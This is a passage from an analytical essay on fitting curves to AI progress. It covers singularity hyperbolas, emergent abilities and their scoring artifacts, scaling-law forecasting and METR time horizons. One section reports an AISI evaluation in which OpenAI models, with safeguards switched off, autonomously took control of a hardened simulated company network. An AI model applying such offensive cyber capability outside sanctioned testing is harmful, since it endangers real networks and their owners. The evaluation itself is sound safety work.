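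Korotayev recognised the mathematical difference but still argues for a link. He cites calculations by Alexey Fomin in which the human population grew by a factor of about 2.8 between one of Panov's revolutions and the next, while the gaps between revolutions shrank by nearly the same factor. If so, the milestone rate is proportional to population, as it would be if more people produce more inventions. This explanation is plausible for the few revolutions in human history, but the same curve, with the same constants, also fits the billions of years before people existed, so population can't explain the whole curve. Korotayev doesn't expect an explosion. Population stopped following its hyperbola decades ago, so he interprets the singularity date as a sign that evolution is passing from acceleration to a long slowdown.

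US patents show that similar combinations need not produce a singularity. Bellina and colleagues treat patents as combinations of technology codes, the patent office's categories. The number of patents rises exponentially with the number of codes, but the number of codes grew only linearly with time until about 1980. Patents therefore grew exponentially over that period, which does not imply a singularity date.

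Their mechanism for milestones is only a conjecture. They allowed every combination because they knew of no specific process behind the events, and they got α from the fit rather than from a separate measurement. It is also hard to see how the origin of the Milky Way could have combined with other milestones to produce later ones.

As in Bellina and colleagues' population model, the singularity disappears if time moves in fixed steps, because each step then adds only a finite number of combinations. To illustrate this, they forecast milestones in 2045 and 2065, on either side of their end date of 2058. But the steps in that forecast shrink, with each gap between milestones equal to the previous one divided by 1.513. Like a hyperbola's doubling times, these gaps have a finite sum, so the milestones converge on about 2103 and the singularity is only postponed. Removing it requires steps with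 a minimum length. Whether such a minimum exists also matters for models in which AI systems improve their successors.

### A Tuesday in 2034

Cam Pedersen looked for a shared end date in AI data in the half-joking essay *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (2026), which comes with a countdown clock. He used five measures:

- scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects;
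- tokens per dollar, meaning how much text a dollar buys from a model, on a logarithmic scale;
- the time between releases of leading models, inverted so that shorter gaps score higher;
- the number of papers about emergence on the preprint server arXiv over the previous twelve months;
- the share of code that AI writes, from figures for the coding assistant Copilot, with just two data points.

Pedersen rescaled each series to run from 0 to 1 and fitted k/(t* − t) + c. Each series had its own k and c, but all five shared the end date t*. He found that choosing the t* with the smallest total error, the obvious method, always gave the latest date he allowed, so a search up to 2100 would return 2100. This happens because a hyperbola with a distant end date is almost a straight line. If the end date is a century away, the slope changes by only about a tenth over five years of data. Series that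 rise steadily or are levelling off therefore fit better the later the end date is.

Pedersen searched each series separately for an end date at which R² peaked and then declined. Only the series on papers about emergence had one, on a Tuesday in 2034. When he left that series out, the date jumped back to the edge of the search range. Leaving out any other series did not change the date. The two Copilot points could not affect it, because a curve with two adjustable parameters passes through both exactly, whatever the end date.

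A peak in R² shows that a series curves upwards, but many curves do that without reaching infinity at a finite date. If a purely exponential quantity doubles every two years and is measured once a year for six years, Pedersen's method still finds a peak, with an R² above 0.999 and an end date between three and four years after the last reading. Further readings would keep moving the date later. To show that the paper count is hyperbolic, Pedersen would have had to compare the hyperbola with an exponential, preferably on later data. He compared it only with other hyperbolas and, in effect, a straight line. He also tried five series and kept the one that gave a date, which makes a chance result more likely than his 95% confidence interval allows for.

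Pedersen acknowledges most of the weaknesses. He says five measures are too few, MMLU scores are close to their ceiling, and the trend will bend at some point. After a reader found errors in three of the MMLU scores, Pedersen corrected them, and the date stayed the same to the millisecond. He interprets the end date as the point where the present trend must break, and concludes that researchers' excitement is accelerating while the machines improve at a constant rate.

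The second half of that conclusion doesn't follow from his fits. He took the logarithm of tokens per dollar before fitting, so a straight line in that fit means exponential growth. MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so they couldn't have followed a hyperbola to its end date, however quickly the models improved. Pedersen says the meaning of the paper count depends on whether excitement in the field comes before progress or after it, which his data can't show.

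## Sudden jumps in language-model test scores

MMLU, one of Pedersen's five measures, also appears in the best-known claim that language models gain abilities suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. On a typical graph, the score stays at the level of guessing until models reach a critical scale, then climbs well above it. They call this a phase transition. It is a threshold model in which the critical quantity is scale, measured by either the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

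"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" includes eight graphs covering five families of models. One shows an arithmetic test from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Scores on it rise above zero at 13 billion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-3 models and at 68 billion for Google's LaMDA models. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer do no better than guessing, while those with 70 to 280 billion do far better. Even at 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM, which has much the same design, later beat guessing at 540 billion parameters.

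The scale at which a model starts to beat guessing varies between model families. DeepMind's Chinchilla and Gopher both beat guessing on MMLU after about 5 × 10^23 training operations, but Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that better training data could also lower the threshold.

Each point on these graphs is a separate model, and there are often very few near the jump. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) gives three of GPT-3's arithmetic scores: 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. With no model between 13 and 175 billion, the score could have jumped at 100 billion or risen steadily. The choice of scale also matters, because growth measured in odds slowed during the apparent jump. The odds of a correct answer grew about sevenfold per doubling of model size before it and less than threefold per doubling during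 it.

### All-or-nothing scoring

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has 30 steps and a single mistake means failure. If the model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it passes with probability p^30.

| Success rate per step | Average number of correct steps | Tasks passed |
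|---|---|---|
| 70% | 21 | 0.002% |
| 80% | 24 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 27 | 4% |
| 95% | 28.5 | 21% |
| 99% | 29.7 | 74% |

The number of correct steps rises steadily, but the models in the top two rows would usually score zero on a test of a hundred such tasks.

Schaeffer and colleagues assume that a model's loss falls as a power of its number of parameters, N. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token (a word or piece of a word), so a lower loss means better prediction. The model then gets every token of an L-token answer right with probability of about exp(−L(N₀/N)^g), where N₀ and g are constants. This probability stays close to zero for small models and then rises towards 1 as N grows, although nothing in the formula changes abruptly.

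They tested the idea on four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, by asking for products of two-digit numbers and sums of four-digit numbers. When only a perfect answer counted, accuracy on the longer answers seemed to jump as model size increased. They then rescored the same answers by the number of tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct them, and the improvement became smooth. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model was above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

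On BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One requires the model's output to match the answer exactly, and the other gives credit only if the correct option is the model's first choice. The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tests use these rules, since widely used rules would account for most of the claims whatever the cause. BIG-Bench also has 220 tests, about 40 scoring rules per test and ten model families, which make nearly 90,000 combinations (the paper's figure is a million), giving many chances for a jump to appear by luck.

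Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps on purpose. They trained networks to reconstruct small photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the photographs with an error below a fixed cutoff, the larger networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

These experiments show that the way a test is scored can produce a jump, and did so in GPT-3's arithmetic. Schaeffer and colleagues say that other emergent abilities could be real. Wei and colleagues had already found that on six BIG-Bench tests the loss improved at model sizes where the score was still flat, but they couldn't tell from this at what size the score would start to rise sharply.

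The formula also limits how sharp a jump the scoring method can produce. To go from passing 10% of 30-step tasks to passing 90%, a model must cut its error rate per step from 7.4% to 0.35%, a factor of 21. For 300-step tasks the factor is 22. Scores on longer tasks therefore rise later, but the rise takes about the same proportional cut in the error rate. If a family of models went from 10% to 90% while its error rate only halved, the jump would need another explanation.

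A jump caused by the scoring method can still matter. Someone who needs all 30 steps done has little use for 27, so the pass rate is the right measure for them. If the scoring argument is right, a forecaster could have predicted the rise by tracking the reliability of single steps.

### Thresholds in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted test scores against loss instead of scale. They trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them 12 tests. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size. On eight tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the English and translated Chinese versions of a set of school maths problems. On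 these, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

The scores climb gradually as loss falls below 2.2, so the threshold marks a change in slope rather than a jump. To check whether the scoring method had caused the threshold, Du and colleagues measured the probability that models gave to the correct option on MMLU and C-Eval. That probability also stayed flat until the same loss. They did not repeat the check on the maths problems, where only an exact answer counts, so scoring could still explain the threshold there.

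Another continuous measure, the Brier score, gave a less clear result. It adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives to the options and the true answer (1 for the correct option, 0 for the rest), so lower is better. It improved both above and below the threshold, but faster below it. Du and colleagues reply that a better Brier score doesn't always mean a better grasp of the task. For example, a model that gives 25% to the correct option and 75% to one wrong option scores 1.125. If it spreads the 75% evenly over three wrong options, it scores 0.75 without being any surer of the right answer. This also weakens an experiment in which Schaeffer and colleagues made jumps in LaMDA's multiple-choice scores disappear by switching to the Brier score.

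The value of 2.2 applies only to this training text and this way of dividing it into tokens. Even within one set of models, different abilities can have different thresholds. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), small models had to recall a sequence they had seen earlier in the input. Once their loss fell to just over 0.10, they could continue the sequence if they were given its next value. They learned to predict that value themselves only when the loss reached about 0.065. Models of different sizes mostly shared these thresholds, although larger ones needed fewer training examples to reach them. Researchers can find a threshold only after some model has crossed it, but they can then use the loss to predict which larger models will cross it.

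### Success by luck

Most scaling graphs show one training run at each model size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models at each size, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, depending on whether the model had learned to add longer numbers.

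The most common score jumped at a certain model size, but the average score and the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually, except among the smallest models. One-layer models always failed, however wide they were, and highly successful runs first appeared at three layers. So the task required a minimum model size, well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact matching with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any single token of the answer. They also found clusters on MMLU. Because training a large model 80 times would be too expensive, they took a trained model with 500 million parameters and, 80 times for each data mixture, reset its last layers at random and retrained it. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most runs scored near zero because they had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice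 format. At 10%, the scores formed two clusters, and above 20%, every run scored at about the level of guessing or better. A model three times as large consistently reached that level at 10%. Because these runs shared most of their training, their scores may vary less than those of runs trained from scratch, or in different ways.

Random variation between training runs can make gradual improvement look like a threshold. Suppose the chance that a run succeeds rises from 20% to 50% to 80% over three model sizes, and a laboratory trains one model of each size. There is a 32% chance that only the largest model succeeds, and the same chance that only the smallest fails. Nearly two-thirds of laboratories would therefore see a clean threshold, half of them between the smallest and middle sizes and half between the middle and largest.

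### Mechanisms for a real transition

The clusters suggest that a model sometimes either has a skill or lacks it. Researchers have proposed several reasons for this. One is that some thresholds follow from the network's design. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer, the usual design for language models, can solve only if it has at least a certain number of layers. The paper presents this as strong evidence against the scoring argument. The evidence is strong for that task, but the threshold applies only to the number of layers, and widening the model doesn't help.

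Grokking is a jump that happens during training. Alethea Power and colleagues named it in 2022, in work on small networks that learned tables of modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. A network could memorise its training examples, do no better than chance on new ones for a long time, and then learn to answer nearly all the new ones. A common explanation is that the network first stores the answers and slowly builds a general rule, which replaces the stored answers because training penalises large parameters. This explanation predicts a jump without any change in model size, long after the score on the training examples is perfect. Language models rarely fit their whole training text that well, but Du and colleagues suggest that they may already have fitted particular patterns in it, such as addition.

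Jumps in single skills are also compatible with a smooth overall curve. Michaud, Liu and colleagues make this argument in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), which treats knowledge as a long list of separate skills, or quanta, that a model either has or lacks. A model learns the most useful ones first. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) gives a short derivation of the resulting curve, which runs roughly as follows:

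- Text calls for the k-th most common skill with a frequency proportional to k^−(1+s), where s is a positive constant.
- A model that has learned the first n skills still loses out on all the rest, and their frequencies add up to roughly n^−s.
- If every skill takes the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the avoidable loss falls as N^−s.
- If every skill takes a minimum number of examples, n grows only as D^(1/(1+s)), where D is the amount of distinct training text, and the avoidable loss falls as D^(−s/(1+s)).

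With s = 0.5, halving the avoidable loss takes four times the parameters or eight times the text.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset on which scaling works this way and identified many apparent quanta in a small language model. They concede that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation for most tasks. Later work by Kangaslahti and colleagues supports part of the account. According to *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), they split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found sudden improvements that did not show in the average loss.

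*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) tests the quanta model's scaling exponents and finds that the model predicts well how loss falls with parameters, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. In the paper's alternative, the domino model, skills are learned in sequence rather than in parallel, and the exponents for parameters and training steps are equal, which seems closer to published results. Whichever model is right, a test score should jump if it depends on one quantum and rise smoothly if it depends on hundreds, and separate thresholds for thousands of skills don't imply a single threshold for general ability.

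In percolation theory, which describes how random links join separate points into a connected whole, many small gains can produce a single threshold. If pairs of facts in a very large set are linked at random, every connected cluster stays tiny as long as each fact has fewer than one link on average. At an average of 1.1 links, the largest cluster contains 18% of the facts, and at 1.5 links it contains 58%. On a task that requires a path between two randomly chosen facts, a model would go from almost always failing to succeeding fairly often, even if it learned links at a constant rate. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) applies the idea to transformers that learn a formal language, an artificial language with exact rules. Experimenters fully control such a language, so they can add facts and check whether the jump moves by the predicted amount.

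### What a phase transition requires

Percolation also meets the standards by which physicists identify phase transitions, and a steep curve is not enough to meet them.

- **Order parameter.** This is a quantity that is zero on one side of the threshold and positive on the other, such as the difference in density between water and steam. In percolation it is the share of facts in the largest cluster.
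- **Sharpening with size.** At exactly one link per fact, the largest cluster contains roughly n^(2/3) of n facts. That is about a fifth of 100 facts, but only 1% of a million, so the threshold is blurred in a small system and becomes sharp in a large one.
- **Exponents.** Near the threshold, the order parameter follows a definite power of the distance from it, about 0.33 for water and 1 for randomly linked facts.

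Test accuracy is a poor order parameter because the scoring rule can distort it. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) makes this point and looks for abrupt changes in continuous measures taken from inside the model.

Sharpening is harder to test on the 2022 graphs because model size is already the horizontal axis, so researchers need a second quantity to vary. The models trained by Du and colleagues come close to allowing this test, with loss treated as the analogue of temperature. A true phase transition should then look sharper in larger models. But their models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters all followed the same curve of score against loss, with no sign of sharpening over a twentyfold range of size.

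The two clusters that Zhao and colleagues found are better evidence of a change in kind, because water and steam also coexist at the boiling point. Completing the comparison would require showing that the range of conditions with two clusters narrows as models grow. Three or four models near a curve's threshold are too few to determine an exponent.

### Broken power laws

Another approach is to describe the jumps without explaining them. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, wanted a universal scaling law that would cover flat stretches, sudden rises and even scores that get worse before they get better. Their curve is a chain of power laws with smooth bends between them. For a score or error y at scale x, the version with one bend is

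y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f).

Here a is the limit that y approaches as scale grows. On logarithmic axes, the distance from that limit has slope −c₀ well before the scale d and slope −(c₀ + c₁) well after it. The parameter f controls how gradual the bend between the two slopes is. Each further bend adds three parameters.

Caballero and colleagues note that with enough bends the curve can fit any smooth function of one variable. A good fit is therefore no evidence for a law, since the curve could have fit any other smooth function too. Even the version with one bend has six parameters, more than the number of GPT-3 models Schaeffer and colleagues could test.

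Extrapolation is a better test. The curve gave the best predictions of five candidate formulas on 69% of image tasks and 75% of language tasks. But unless otherwise stated, the points used for fitting already included the region around a bend. The results therefore show that the curve can follow a change that has begun, but not that it can predict a change before it begins.

Whether the curve gives any warning of a bend depends on f. With c₁ = 1 and a gradual bend (f = 1), the curve is already 9% below the old trend at a tenth of the critical scale, and a third below it at half. With f = 0.1, the gap at half the critical scale is only 0.01%, which no benchmark could detect. A forecaster with data only up to that point could put the bend almost anywhere beyond it, or leave it out. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) objects that most methods produce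 a single best curve, and offers a range of possible curves instead. A range represents the uncertainty better, but before a sharp bend it depends almost entirely on how common the forecaster assumed such bends to be.

### Forecasting a score that is still zero

Test scores are harder to predict than the loss, even when their curves have no sharp bends. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces part of the difficulty to the wrong options in multiple-choice tests. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 40% gets the point if three wrong options have 20% each, but not if one of them has 45%. A forecaster therefore also has to predict how the model will divide the remaining probability among the wrong options.

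A small model that scores zero may still be improving. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Hinted Scaling Laws* by giving models part of a worked solution, giving them the whole solution with some words hidden, or letting a stronger model influence the choice of each token. As the amount of help H increased, accuracy rose smoothly, even in models that got almost nothing right without help. More help had much the same effect as more training, so they modelled accuracy as an S-shaped function of β₁C + β₂H + β₃, where C is the logarithm of the number of training operations. They then set H = 0 to forecast accuracy without help.

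Van Adrichem and colleagues tried this on Delphi, a family of models that differ in the amount of training, and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Without hints, the Delphi models score close to zero up to about 10^22 training operations. Using only models with at most 10^20 operations, they predicted the score of a model with 10^23 to within 3 percentage points of the actual 25.9%. A standard curve fitted to the scores without hints was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when they added models with up to 10^22 operations. Across several model families and three tests, hints cut the typical error from 21 points to 4.3.

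This is strong evidence that the seemingly sudden ability on GSM8K had been building up over at least a thousandfold range of training. However, the large models' scores already existed. Delphi also has only one model at the top size, so chance variation between runs could have changed the score being predicted. The method also needs worked solutions or a stronger model to give the help, and there may be neither for abilities that no person or model has yet.

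Other recent methods assume less about the shape of the curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network on the past progress of many models and uses it to predict later progress. On 66 tests, its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves. The method doesn't need one formula for scores that variously rise, level off and fall, but it would probably fail to predict a kind of jump that never occurred in its training data. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) forecasts the upper range of scores that models can reach with a given amount of computing power, because models with the same amount can score very differently after further training.

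### Three models and one simulated network

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published what looks like a sudden jump from no success to complete success. It had built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in, and asked OpenAI's models to take control of the network's research systems. *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

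Passing shows that a model can do the whole task under the conditions of the test, and 11 successes out of 11 are unlikely to be luck. A model with a true success rate of 76% would succeed in all 11 attempts only about one time in twenty. But the conditions were favourable. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and that nobody was defending the network. A setup error also let the Astra models start further inside the network than AISI had intended.

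The failures of GPT-5.6 Sol are much less informative, because it may have been nowhere near success or may have got stuck at the last obstacle every time. If it made ten attempts, a true success rate as high as 26% would still produce ten failures about one time in twenty. If the task is a chain of independent steps, going from 26% to 76% requires cutting the error rate per step roughly fivefold, however many steps there are. That would be a large improvement between two models, but the scores would be the same if GPT-6 Astra had gained one essential skill and was otherwise no better.

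A count of completed steps would help, as it did on an earlier and easier AISI network with 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack on that network in 3 of 10 attempts, and that no earlier model had completed it. Mythos Preview finished 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, finished 16. If all steps were equally hard and each attempt ended at the first failure, those averages would correspond to success rates of about 98% and 95% per step. At those rates, ten attempts each would give about five full successes for Mythos Preview and two for Opus 4.6, somewhat more than the three and zero that AISI observed. A modest gain in reliability could therefore account for most of the difference.

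Tests with many separate problems also give a finer comparison. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on finding flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on problems labelled easy, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any problems in the top category. GPT-6 Astra was much better, but the older model already had some of the ability.

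Help Net Security quotes AISI's finding that the Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which no model had done on AISI's earlier networks. A scoring rule can't create this behavior, and it may be a change in kind. But the earlier networks had planted routes for the models to find, so they required less original research. The relevant comparison is therefore with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same network as the Astra models.

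Once a model passes 100% of the time, the pass rate also can't show that the next model is better, as GPT-6.2 Astra clearly was. Its typical successful run took 15 hours and cost $168, compared with 43 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. With a limit of $300 per run, GPT-6 Astra would have failed more than half the time and GPT-6.2 Astra would have passed more than half the time, so the apparent jump would have been smaller and part of it would have appeared with the later model. AISI has found more generally that raising the limit on computing power in its tests changes both how capable models appear and how fast they seem to be improving.

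## The METR time-horizon curve and the rival shapes fitted to it

Pass rates cannot exceed 100%, so METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, converts them into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure. A horizon can keep rising as long as METR can find longer tasks. The chart of these horizons has become the best-known evidence that AI is improving exponentially, and people have since fitted a hyperbola, a sigmoid and several other curves to mostly the same data points.

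### How METR makes one point

METR's suite had 170 tasks in 2025 and has had 228 since January 2026, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR pays professionals to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours average to two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate for those.

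The AI model then attempts each task, typically six to eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

success rate = 1/(1 + (m/H)^s)

Here m is how long the task takes a human. H is the 50% horizon, because the formula gives one half when m equals H, and s controls how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is H × (1/4)^(1/s). For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, H is about 12 hours and the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes, so s is about 0.6. On this curve, the model has an 81% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 37% chance of completing a 30-hour one.

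A 12-hour horizon refers to the time people need for a task, not the time the model works alone. AI agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. A model's chance of success also varies among 12-hour tasks, so it isn't 50% on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts at the same task therefore add less information than the same number of independent attempts would. Nguyen and Fithian found that when one model attempted one task repeatedly, every attempt had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

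### The line through the points

METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The March 2025 fit covered models from 2019 through Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and gave a doubling time of about seven months. Kwa and colleagues noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. Later models made this more likely, and the usual estimate of the doubling time became about four months.

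METR calculates each horizon without using the release date, so the method does not force the points onto a line. But because the horizons range from seconds to hours, the R² of 0.98 that METR reported is weak evidence that a line is the right shape, as R² was for Modis's milestones.

The essay *METR Time Horizons* argues instead for a broken line, with a doubling time of seven months before 2024 and 3.5 months afterwards. The later rate is about tenfold growth a year. The essay allows that the change could come from METR's choice of tasks, but notes that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024. The choice of tasks does affect the estimate. When METR moved to the larger suite in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time for models since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

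The difference between a seven-month and a four-month doubling time matters within a year. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours in late November 2025, the slower rate gives a horizon of 16 hours one year later, and the faster rate gives 40.

### When the models outgrew the tasks

By early 2026 the best models were passing many of METR's longest tasks, and the newest points on the time-horizon curve became very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR warned, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." To put an upper limit on a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model mostly fails, and it had few of them left.

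Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. By a rough calculation, a success rate near 50% on 31 tasks would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, even if the tasks were independent. Because Opus 4.6's success rate falls slowly with task length, an error of that size moves its estimated horizon by a factor of about three in either direction.

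The middle of the range also has few tasks. According to a comment on *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, only 14 tasks are one to four hours long, the range in which most of 2025's progress took place. Opus 4.5 passed about a quarter of the two-to-four-hour tasks but about half of the four-to-16-hour tasks.

In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry examined how much the results depend on choices in the analysis. METR had just corrected a penalty term that made every success curve too shallow, and the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Barry then varied other choices and recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6, the model closest to the limit of the suite.

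| Choice | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as passed | 9 hours |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Correct for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leave out public tasks and correct for errors | 5 hours 20 minutes |

In the second row, a model with better results gets a shorter horizon. A few failures on very easy tasks make the logistic curve shallower, so it crosses 50% later. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper, so it crosses 50% earlier. The drop in the third row comes almost entirely from a handful of research-engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

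Barry was least sure about the errors in the human times. He estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are therefore more likely to be overestimates, which inflates the best models' horizons. To correct for this, Barry added more noise to the times, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. He warns against relying on the exact results, because the same amount of added noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

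Barry found that reasonable analysis choices mostly give estimates within METR's published interval, and he considers the selection of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the analysis. The corrections still matter for curve fitting, because they lower the last points most and barely change the 50% horizons of earlier models. The errors they fix could therefore produce an upward bend at the end of the chart.

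### Is a tenfold gain always the same gain?

METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and let difficulty follow any rising curve shared by all models. The curve they found is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart.

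Their version predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit better than METR's did, on all twelve scores they used. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era models, whose horizons fall in the flat stretch. They don't dispute the exponential trend. Their estimates of each model's underlying ability, without conversion into human time, matched METR's log horizons almost perfectly after rescaling.

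Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relation between task length and difficulty should stay straight beyond the present limit of about a day. Even if AI kept improving at the same pace, the chart could change shape. If week-long tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than day-long ones, horizons would jump and the chart would resemble a hyperbola. If difficulty rose steeply instead, the chart would level off like a logistic curve.

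### The longer tasks of November 2026

METR wrote in its February 2026 progress report that even the larger suite was nearly saturated. When it added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May, it included a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented a new suite on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

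This is a real test of the exponential because METR had published the method and the trend beforehand. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher calculates that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. A work week is about 40 hours, so the seven-month doubling time was too long and the four-month one was about right. The test would be stronger if the tasks had stayed the same. The human times for the added tasks are also estimates, which were the least reliable kind of human time in the old suite.

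METR also tested models on work that needs judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models were asked to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single horizon can't describe both this kind of work and coding. METR has found similar exponential trends in several other fields, but expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

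### A hyperbola and its correction

Soon after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, a forum post claimed that time horizons were growing toward infinity. Its author had suggested years earlier, by analogy with critical points in physics, that some measure of technological progress should diverge before a singularity. The post fitted the hyperbola C/(t* − t)^q to METR's horizons, where t* is the date when the horizon becomes infinite. The fitted date was 6 November 2025 for q = 1, 6 May 2026 for q = 2, and 15 November 2026 for q = 3. The last is two days after von Foerster's date for an infinite population.

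Even with q = 1, the hyperbola's squared error was only a third of the exponential's. The error kept falling until q reached 40, but the author stopped at 3, partly because such exponents in physics are usually close to 1. Stopping there obscured the better fit at q = 40, which suggests that an exponential should fit well too, because a hyperbola with a very large q and a distant end date is almost an exponential.

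Another forum user traced this to the code, which fitted the hyperbola to the raw horizons but the exponential to their logarithms, and then compared their errors on the raw horizons. When the user fitted both curves to the raw horizons, the exponential had a total squared error of 0.107, against 0.141 for the hyperbola with q = 2. Fitting both to the logarithms also favoured the exponential. The author agreed and added a correction to the post.

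The refitted exponential, which now depended mostly on the longest horizons, doubled every 4.5 months rather than every seven. The critic also fitted a double exponential and an S-curve. The double exponential looked almost the same as the exponential over the data but grew much faster afterwards. The S-curve had a slightly lower error, partly because it had more parameters, and predicted slower growth. He recommended the exponential for short forecasts and extreme caution beyond that.

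All three end dates have passed, and the longest horizon is about a week. This rules out the hyperbolas the author considered physically reasonable, but not the whole family, because the same fits with q = 4 and q = 5 put the end date in May and December 2027.

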